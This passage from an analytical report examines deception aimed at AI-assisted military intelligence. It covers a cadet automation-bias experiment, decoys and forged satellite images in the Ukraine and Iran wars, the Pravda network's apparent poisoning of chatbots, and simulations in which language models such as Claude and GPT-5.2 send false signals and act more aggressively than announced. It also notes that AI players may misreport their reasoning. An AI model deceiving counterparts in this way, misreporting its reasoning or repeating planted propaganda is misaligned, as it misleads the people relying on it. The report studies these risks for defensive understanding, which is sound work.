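In the second experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

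| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer, fully trained adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in training | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which barely affected the public. Neither group treated AI advice very differently from human advice. Overall switching rates are higher in the paper's summary tables (23% for the public and 14% for the cadets), but the contrast between the groups is similar.

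The last row probably understates how persuasive wrong advice was. It seems to include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets who started with the right answer gave it up. These estimates are very rough because practice had no time limit.

It is less clear what made the cadets more careful. They scored 0.41 on the scale of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, which would fit the earlier finding that resistance returns as knowledge grows. But when Kahn and colleagues accounted for several differences together, only being at West Point predicted who followed wrong advice, while AI background and success in practice did not. The researchers suggest that military training may explain this. The cadets also all attended one American academy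 and took the survey three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44% of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45% of the public's. Because the advice was right in only about half of all such rounds, these figures imply that people rejected correct advice roughly 90% of the time. That is plausible only if the count includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, so the figures can't be taken as a measure of distrust. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

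### When human review would help

The cadets could correct the machine because the easier pictures contained enough information to answer the question. A reviewer in Tovland could likewise catch a truck mislabelled as a launcher, but one who looked again at Karsia's decoys would only repeat the machine's mistake. To detect the decoys, the reviewer would need information the machine had not seen, such as a report on whether the missile brigade was still in barracks.

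A deceived system is most likely to mislead its reviewer when the reviewer has come to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Years of correct reports that no attack was coming would therefore make Tovland's officers less likely to question the one that Karsia had corrupted. The aircraft experiment could not fully measure this danger because it tested only wrong answers that the adviser had actively recommended, and not whether people notice when a system fails to report ships.

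Distrusting a system can also cause harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Whether review helps overall depends on how common deception is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 machine reports are false, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. The reviewer then rejects 30 false reports and 95 true ones, so review is worthwhile only if accepting a false report does more than three times as much harm as losing a true one. If half the reports were false, the same reviewer would reject 300 false reports and only 50 true ones. Tovland's staff would have to decide how sceptical to be without knowing how common deception was.

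The order of work may also matter. Everyone in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, but the officer in Tovland reads the machine's page first, so the cadets' low error rate may not apply to her.

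## Deception observed in Ukraine, Iran and on the open web

The cadets and analysts in those experiments judged invented material, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have tried to deceive opponents who may be using AI to interpret what they see. The main questions in each case are whether the deception took place, whether it reached an official AI system and whether it changed a decision.

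Ryan and Singer explain that under American doctrine a deception plan must lead the enemy commander to take a particular action, and the enemy's sensors and intelligence staff are normally just a means of influencing him. Outsiders can seldom trace that influence, because governments keep secret what their software reported and why their leaders acted. Fakes on social media are much easier to collect, so they make up a large part of the public record even though they are probably the least important to an intelligence staff.

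| Case | Did the deception take place? | Did it reach an official AI system? | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | Unknown | Yes, if Ukrainian officials are right that Russia fired at them |
| Fake radio call near Pokrovsk, 2025 | Yes, according to the caller | No sign of it | Yes, Russian soldiers left their bunker |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | The tyres are real, but their purpose is disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
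| Decoys and staged movements before the attack on Iran | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dummy missile launchers in Iran | Yes, according to US assessments | Probably | Probably, by drawing strikes |
| Picture of a "destroyed" American radar | Yes | Unknown | No known case |
| Aircraft painted on the ground in Iran | Unconfirmed | Only a public chatbot, which repeated the claim | Unknown |
| Pravda network of websites | Yes | Only public chatbots, as far as is known | No known case |

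### Decoys and fake signals in Ukraine

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials said Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. An American diplomat told the paper that Russia claimed to have hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent. Some of the excess may have been propaganda, but strikes on decoys would also produce it. The Post didn't mention recognition software, and a person watching drone video could easily mistake a decoy for a launcher without it.

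Russia uses decoys on a larger scale in the air. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that Russia has mixed into its attacks since 2024. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone looks like an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks.

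Each decoy costs less than $10,000, whereas a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If Ukraine fired a $500,000 missile at each of 100 decoys, it would spend $50 million to destroy objects worth less than $1 million. Ukraine has therefore developed interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. The decoys are a good example of ambiguity-increasing deception because they work even though Ukraine knows that many of the incoming drones are harmless, as long as it can't tell which ones.

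Maurin also gives a rare first-hand account of a deception and its immediate effect. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His side wanted to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day but didn't know who held it. Maurin knew the Russians were listening to Ukrainian radio, so he used it to call for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and starting to search the trench. He concluded that the Russians had heard the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to check, apparently with a prisoner.

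The call changed what the soldiers did and revealed who held the trench. It also gave the Ukrainians feedback within minutes, which a state trying to mislead a rival's leaders would seldom get. But Maurin says he saw people react, and he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a fake signature to work best the first time an enemy meets it, because a model trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise it. RAND's retraining test with radar reflectors supports this. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

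Ukrainian forces also used sound to deceive Russian troops near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ryan and Singer report that drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Robotic ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere, and Ukraine took a section of trench without sending any soldiers across the line. The Russians had never faced an attack of that kind, so the outcome doesn't show how much the voices contributed.

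### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base in Russia. A NATO official told CNN that Russia probably meant the tyres to protect the bombers from drones. Others suggested that the tyres would hide some of the aircraft's heat.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a CSIS event in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Press reports took this to mean that Russia put tyres on its aircraft to confuse missiles that find their target by comparing a camera's view with a stored image. But Moore was describing a weakness of the software, and Russia has not publicly explained the tyres.

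Even a meaningless pattern on a car's roof greatly lowered a detector's score in Woo and Lee's digital tests, so the irregular dark shapes of tyres on a wing could plausibly confuse a model that had never seen them. But developers could train a new model on the many photographs of bombers with tyres. The supposed target was also a missile's guidance system, which has seconds to find its aim point. Analysts looking at the satellite photographs easily recognised the bombers under the tyres.

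In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and hit bombers at several bases, including some with tyres on their wings. Ukraine's security service said that people flew the drones and that AI took over if the connection failed. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether the tyres would have confused software working alone.

### Before the attack on Iran

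Israel and the United States tried to hide the timing of the attack that began on 28 February 2026. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR that generals kept their cars out of their usual parking spots at headquarters that night, in case Iranian spotters were watching. In the preceding days, American warplanes were parked in southern Israel to draw attention away from Ramat David, the northern base where Israel was preparing its own jets. NPR suggests that Iran may have been using Chinese satellite imagery to watch.

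*לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (וולמן, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site Ynet that draws partly on a Wired report, describes inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets displayed at Israeli air bases and American sites in the region, and armoured vehicles driven to unimportant destinations. Meanwhile, President Trump spoke publicly of progress in negotiations. This was all meant to make the forces appear to be training as usual or preparing only to defend themselves, a disguise similar to the one Egypt used in 1973.

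The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which is consistent with Iran being surprised. But the attackers might have achieved surprise without decoys. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks, and Israel located Khamenei through hacked traffic cameras, according to NPR's official. NPR's details depend on that one anonymous official, who had an obvious interest in making the operation look clever. Neither account establishes that Iranian analysts noticed the decoys or that they used AI to study satellite images.

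A state's claims that it was deceived need the same care. The Week's *‘Good cop, bad cop’* (2026) covers one such claim, made about strikes in June 2026 by Raja News, an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Trump had reportedly decided to delay an attack on Iranian energy sites, and the outlet claimed that he and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had staged a disagreement to lower Iran's guard. But events would have looked much the same from Tehran if the two leaders really had disagreed and Trump had then changed his mind.

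### Dummy launchers during the bombing

Iran's dummy missile launchers are the most likely case so far of a deception that reached an official AI system. Analysts believe that many of the places American and allied aircraft bombed contained dummy installations, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, which relays the New York Times. Ynetnews, relaying the same newspaper, reports that American officials didn't know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real.

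US forces were using Maven to help choose targets, so any dummy they bombed had probably appeared in the system. But no public account describes how a particular dummy got onto a target list. A recognition model may have marked it as a launcher, or an analyst may have added it from a photograph. Calculating the deception's success rate would require knowing how many dummies Iran put out and how many the Americans saw and ignored, and neither number is public.

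The dummies could also have distorted Washington's picture of the whole war. Suppose a country starts with 400 launchers and its enemy destroys 200 objects that look like launchers. If all of them were real, 200 launchers remain. If half were dummies, 300 remain, and the country can fire 50% more missiles than its enemy expects. Even attackers who know about the dummies face this problem unless they can tell afterwards which wrecks were real.

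By May 2026, intelligence assessments suggested that Trump and his advisers had overestimated the damage the US military could do to Iranian missile sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Decoys may have contributed, but they were only one of several problems. American officials struggled to work out how many launchers had been inside the bunkers and caves that US forces had bombed. Iranian crews dug launchers out and repaired them, sometimes within hours. Overconfidence in Washington could have produced the same error without any decoys.

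The United States has used decoys over Iran as well. In *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) describe wreckage that appeared in September as the clearest evidence yet. The ADM-160 is a small flying decoy that looks like an aircraft on radar. A radar crew that reacts to one reveals where its radar is and that it still works, much as the soldiers at Kotlyne revealed themselves by searching the trench.

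### A forged picture of real damage

In the first days of the war, the state-aligned Iranian newspaper Tehran Times posted a "before vs after" satellite picture of an American radar in Qatar that it said had been completely destroyed. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain, taken the year before. A row of parked cars stood in exactly the same positions in the original and the supposed aftermath.

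However, Iran really had damaged the American radar. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reports that the Financial Times found the damage in genuine satellite images from Planet Labs. An analyst who exposed the forgery and concluded that the radar was intact would have been wrong.

If Tehran would have published the picture whether or not its attack had succeeded, proving it fake doesn't help establish whether the radar was hit. A staff that had put the chance of a hit at 50% should keep that estimate. Forgery-detection software can help the staff rule out the picture, but they still need better evidence to find out what happened in Qatar.

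Another fake showed damage to an American base in Bahrain. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told The National (2026) that an AI mock-up of the naval base there had turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) also describes fake images of a base in Bahrain, but says the real damage was different. The two sources may be referring to different images.

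Iran also used AI to hide damage. וולמן reports that Iranian forgers removed craters and burn marks from genuine commercial images of bombed air bases and of oil refineries near Abadan. Governments with their own satellites could take another picture. The altered images were more likely to mislead people who had only the published versions, including anyone using a search tool that had stored them as evidence.

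### The painted aircraft

On 4 March 2026 the Israeli military posted blurry infrared video of a strike on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. The helicopter's outline looked much the same after the explosion, so people online decided that Israel had bombed a painting of a helicopter. People soon posted jokes about the strike, along with pictures that looked like satellite photographs of painted jets.

Open's *Iran, il giallo degli aerei “dipinti” nelle basi aeree per beffare Israele* (2026), an Italian fact check, found that pictures of planes supposedly painted at Iranian air bases to fool Israel were too sharp to have come from a satellite. They also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add to images they generate. AFP found the same watermark, along with meaningless coordinates, in a similar picture.

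The fact check correctly concludes that the pictures don't show a real Iranian tactic, but a fake illustration can't disprove the rumour. Painting aircraft on a runway would be cheap and sensible, and the helicopter in the video could have been a dummy or an old wreck. No independent source has confirmed that Iran painted any aircraft to attract strikes.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, repeated a disputed claim about decoys as fact. Ajker Patrika's *ইরানে বিমান-হেলিকপ্টারের ছবিতে মার্কিন-ইসরায়েলি হামলা! ভাইরাল ভিডিওটি কি সত্য*, a Bengali fact check, describes an 11-second clip that an account on X presented as a strike on painted F-14 fighters. When a user asked about the clip, Grok replied that it showed flat, painted decoys at Mehrabad airport in Tehran, and more than 400,000 people saw the answer. In fact, Israel had posted the footage in June 2025, during an earlier war. Israel says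 the aircraft were real, while Iran says they were mock-ups.

Palantir's technology chief named xAI, Grok's developer, among the suppliers of models for Maven. Maven would not necessarily make the same mistake, because a military system with its own images of Mehrabad has much more information than a chatbot answering a stranger on social media.

### From a Revolutionary Guards platform to German newsrooms

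Iranian pictures also reached respected news outlets through ordinary commercial channels. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* traces photographs from an agency called SalamPix to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to German image databases. The affected outlets included Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR. Der Spiegel removed several pictures that were very likely AI-generated. An Iranian photographer admitted that he had supplied images from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards without labelling their origin.

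The missing label is a separate problem from the AI-generated pictures. A genuine photograph from the Revolutionary Guards can mislead if the Guards chose what it shows and readers think an independent photographer took it. An AI-image detector would not flag it. An editor would know to be careful only if the photograph came with an accurate record of its provenance.

Each company in the chain made the pictures look more trustworthy, because a German editor saw a French agency's name and a reader saw Der Spiegel's. If a search tool collected pages from several of these outlets, a language model might treat them as independent reports by reputable newspapers. The incident shows that material from a state at war can appear in the kind of source that most models in Schuster and colleagues' tests favoured, but there is no evidence that any government's system used these pictures.

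### When satellite pictures arrive late

The best way to expose a fake satellite picture is to compare it with a genuine one taken after the supposed event. During a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, pictures online appeared to show the civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar, told AFP that its images had helped it confirm the pictures were false. Planet Labs' images did the same in Qatar by showing what had really happened to the radar.

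Soon after the war with Iran began, these comparisons became much harder. The Decoder reports that Planet Labs extended its delay in releasing high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases from four days to two weeks. Vantor also stopped releasing images of American and allied bases. A fake posted on the day of an attack could therefore circulate for two weeks before journalists had a new Planet image to compare it with, and by then the crisis might be over.

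The reason for the restrictions is disputed. Both companies told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders. But Binnie said that the American government had "effectively told" satellite companies not to publish conflict-related images of the Middle East. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked informally, but that is speculation.

The United States and Israel had their own satellites, so the delay probably made little difference to their official assessments. It would matter more to a smaller state that buys its images, and to any AI system that relies on open sources. Iran also gained an audience for its own pictures. Binnie noted that Iranian sources were publishing some satellite images, and people had verified enough of them to give the sources some credibility. Garbo had earned his German controllers' trust in the same way.

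### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that let anyone zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, requested images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bombed hospital in Gaza, and the tool blocked none of them. NPR's reporters generated a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the nuclear weapons researcher Matt Korda shows a fake Russian missile silo that he made next to a real one.

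Google first defended the tool, pointing out that every picture contained the SynthID mark, which users could check for. According to The National's *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (2026), a note under Google's reply on X said that the mark covered only the AI-generated part of a picture. In the examples tested, that part was less than 25% of the image. Google withdrew the tool a day after launching it and said it would work on stronger safeguards.

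Satellite images used to be an index in Jervis's sense. Jake Godin, of the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that they had been "kind of a safe bet" for verifying events because they were hard to fake. Anyone can now fake one by typing a sentence, but people who remember when it was hard may go on trusting them. A government that downloads images directly from its own satellite is less exposed, because a forger would have to break into the system to replace one.

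Korda doesn't think such pictures are likely to start wars or influence targeting on their own. He worries more about panic, confusion and sudden changes in public opinion. He also expects governments to dispute genuine evidence with fakes, such as a picture of suspicious tunnels under a school they have bombed. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) make a similar argument in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt. They open with the strike on the school in Minab. False claims about that strike spread without any sophisticated forgery. One post, seen by more than 750,000 people, blamed a failed Iranian missile, and the verification group GeoConfirmed refuted it.

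Published examples probably make fake satellite pictures look easier to expose than they are. Forgers left parked cars in the same places, wrote nonsense where the coordinates should be, or used a Google tool that marks its output. A state could train its own generator that leaves no mark and have someone check the pictures for mistakes. If the pictures succeeded, nobody would list them as fakes. Whaley's collection of historical deceptions probably has the opposite bias, making deception look harder to expose than it is.

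### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites, in dozens of languages, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The sites attract few human readers. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, described the network in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network might be intended to get its articles into language models' training data rather than to reach people. It estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

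In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways, for a total of 450 questions. The chatbots repeated the false claim 33% of the time, refuted it 48% of the time and otherwise gave no useful answer.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller problem in an August 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. Some of those references came with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

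The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard picked claims it already knew the network had promoted. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for text that would help spread it. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot can be misled or misused, but it can't show how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda. The two teams also tested somewhat different chatbots several months apart.

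Alyukov and colleagues also disagree about the cause. They found that chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered, which researchers call *data voids*. If a chatbot searches the web and finds only one article on a subject, it may use that article regardless of who wrote it. This could happen even if the network hadn't influenced any model's training. Audits of finished chatbots can't settle the question, because a false answer may look the same whether the model learned the claim in training or found it in a web search. The cause matters for defence because an operator can block a website immediately but may have to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

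Data voids are likely to occur in a crisis. In the hours after a missile brigade leaves its barracks, there may be no reliable article about where it is going, and a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can quickly fill the gap. A low error rate on ordinary political questions is therefore only limited evidence that a system would be accurate in a crisis. But both audits tested public chatbots, and an official system would probably have intercepts and satellite images as well as web pages. No published audit shows whether a government's situation-assessment system has ever retrieved a Pravda article.

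### Error and overuse in the Iran war

Military AI can fail without deception. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis from nearly nine months after the war began, describes a campaign that hit 13,000 targets in its first month without bringing victory. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with success. His criticism is of how people used the system, and it would apply even if every target had been real.

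The errors O'Connor describes also did not result from deception. They include the outdated intelligence behind the Minab school strike, which went ahead after people ignored warnings, according to media reports citing American officials. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was nobody checking the results afterwards. Better checking would also help against deception, but the article gives no evidence that Iran corrupted Maven's data or exploited its models.

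CNN reported in September 2026 that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of the Newsweek article, the mistake became clear only after American forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship. One of CNN's sources said the incident had nearly started a war.

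Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, says that a person wrote the analysis but relied on false claims from an AI model. The claims led to a military decision even though they had passed through a human analyst. These reports don't identify a deceiver, and language models often generate false claims without anyone deceiving them. The reports also don't explain where the model got its claims about the ship, so readers can't tell whether it fabricated them or repeated them from a source.

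## Simulated crises and negotiation games

Outsiders can't trace how the false claim about the Chinese ship led to a military decision, but in a simulated crisis researchers can record what each side announced, what it did and what its opponent expected. Most simulations with language models don't include an opponent who might be lying. In a 2026 study that included one, the models often recognised that an opponent was unreliable but still failed to predict its most dangerous moves. It is much less clear that false statements caused the escalation in that study.

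### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them. Returning all forces to their starting positions scored 0, a first limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

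Both sides moved at the same time, and afterwards each could check whether the other had done what it had signaled. In his account of the procedure, Payne writes that neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn, but elsewhere he describes signals as a way to communicate before moving. If signals did arrive a turn late, a false one couldn't mislead anyone about the move it accompanied and could only affect the sender's reputation. Karsia's decoys, by contrast, reached Tovland before the fleet sailed.

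| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action more aggressive than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action less aggressive than signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Forecast within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Underestimated the opponent by 200 points or more | 6% | 11% | 8% |
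| Wins in 12 games against other models | 8 | 6 | 4 |

An action matched its signal if their scores were less than 50 points apart. The milder actions have similar scores and the nuclear ones are far apart, so a model could announce a diplomatic protest (3), send troops across the border (50) and still be scored as matching its signal. Payne reports that Claude matched its signals in 84% of its low-level moves but exceeded them in 70% of mid-level and 60% of high-level ones. He interprets this as Claude deliberately earning trust and then exploiting it, but the scoring may explain part of the difference. The private reasoning he quotes as Claude's admission is also weak evidence of deceit, because Claude was explaining why it had acted more aggressively than it expected its opponent to act, not why its signal was false.

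The models detected unreliability in their opponents. In two games, Gemini remarked that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more action than it took. In one of them, Gemini raised the possibility that the empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and a simulated accident escalated the warning to all-out war.

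In the other game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only conventional operations. On turn 19 it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, but Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for bluffing, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. GPT-5.2's last signal was true, but its record of unfulfilled threats misled Gemini, much as Hitler's postponements had made accurate warnings look false in 1941.

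Opponents also failed to adjust to Claude's habit of going further than it had signaled, although their record of its recent turns showed the pattern. Like the models that flagged a margin of error as suspicious but still relied on the source, these models could describe a problem without changing their conclusions.

Past behaviour was an especially poor guide to what a model would do when the crisis had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Opponents that predicted restraint from its earlier moves failed to predict how it would act when it was about to lose. Each deadline came with a different story, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

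### How the games ended

Of the 21 games, 18 or 19 ended in a knockout, in which one side gained a decisive lead in territory. The count depends on which of the paper's figures is used. Territory at the time limit decided the rest. In 95% of games, at least one side chose an action scoring 450 or more, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, although two of the actions above that score are threats against cities, not strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice raised GPT-5.2's choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly.

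The game's rules encouraged nuclear threats because the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A concession therefore almost guaranteed a loss. The results show that the models would use nuclear threats to win such a game, but are weaker evidence of what a model would advise a government that mainly wanted to avoid war.

One scenario came close to testing a false warning. Both players began with a briefing that their intelligence services had high confidence the other was about to launch a massive nuclear strike. In one game, Claude started by pulling its forces back, noting that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable. It later escalated gradually and won. In another game, Gemini launched all-out war on turn 4. GPT-5.2 had by then issued three final nuclear warnings and used nuclear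 weapons, so the false warning wasn't Gemini's only reason. No game used the same scenario without the warning, so the warning's effect wasn't measured.

The simulated accidents provide more evidence of misreading. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than its player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, though the instructions suggested considering this, and Payne gives examples of opponents treating accidents as deliberate aggression. A real strike is normally an index of intention, but here it misled the observer though no one had planned a deception.

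Twenty-one games are enough to show that these things can happen, but too few to show how often. Claude's record against GPT-5.2 under deadlines, for example, comes from three games. The models also acted as national leaders, whereas a situation-assessment system gives information or advice to people who can reject it.

The models' written reasoning is only partial evidence of why they acted. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of the value of a war game played once or twice comes from the debriefing, where people explain their decisions. It also warns that AI players may misreport their reasoning. Payne reduced this problem by making the models write their assessments before choosing an action, so they couldn't invent reasons afterwards, but a model can still act for reasons other than the ones it wrote down.

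### How instructions and setup change escalation

Researchers had reported escalation by language models before, most prominently in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model play eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. They tested five models, all now obsolete, and all escalated. GPT-4-Base, the only one its developer had not trained on human feedback, was the worst.

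Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied by running a simplified version of the setup with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is, and added short instructions to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
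|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. An instruction to write down de-escalation strategies before acting reduced it much more. It also eliminated nuclear actions, which had already been rare, at 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across ten games with eight nations.

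Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is premature to call for restrictions on language models in national security. Their results do show that a high escalation score is not a fixed property of a model. But they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a model that didn't respond to an invasion could have scored well. They also didn't plant any false reports. An instruction that makes a system less likely to escalate regardless of the evidence might reduce false alarms but cause more missed warnings.

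A deceiver could exploit the same sensitivity. If adding fewer than 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, a hidden instruction of similar length might increase it without changing any of the facts, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found an even larger effect from wording. It asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against a rival that couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese lowered the rate to 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

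Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The prompt made a launch the winning move and never mentioned civilians, so the percentages don't predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis. They do show that the language a model reasons in can affect its advice as much as the evidence does. Tovland might translate Karsia's messages and let its system reason in either language without realising that the choice mattered.

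### Why single runs are unreliable

Models look much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, including 76 about escalation, and asked for one recommendation in each. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and repeated every prompt five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

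The contrast with Payne's 95% comes partly from what each study counted. His figure is a share of games, and a single choice by either side was enough for a game to count. Of roughly 650 choices, his tables list 28, or about 4%, that scored 450 or more and were followed by another turn. Including choices that scored this high on final turns would raise that percentage. His games also had opponents who escalated over many turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues described a situation once and offered five possible responses.

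The models often gave a different answer when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical situations, the model chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

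This instability complicates any test of deception. If a model recommends a nuclear threat once in five runs without any false evidence, a single nuclear threat after it sees decoys does not show that the decoys caused it. A researcher would need to compare many runs with the decoys to many without them. The model would also need a way to ask for more information, which may be the best response to a suspicious report but was not an option in the multiple-choice format.

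### Promises and betrayals in *Diplomacy*

The board game *Diplomacy* makes it easier to test whether a player can detect a lie. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so everyone can compare what another player promised with what that player did. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses data from twelve games between people who labelled their own messages as true or false. Of the 17,289 messages, 842 (about 5%) were lies.

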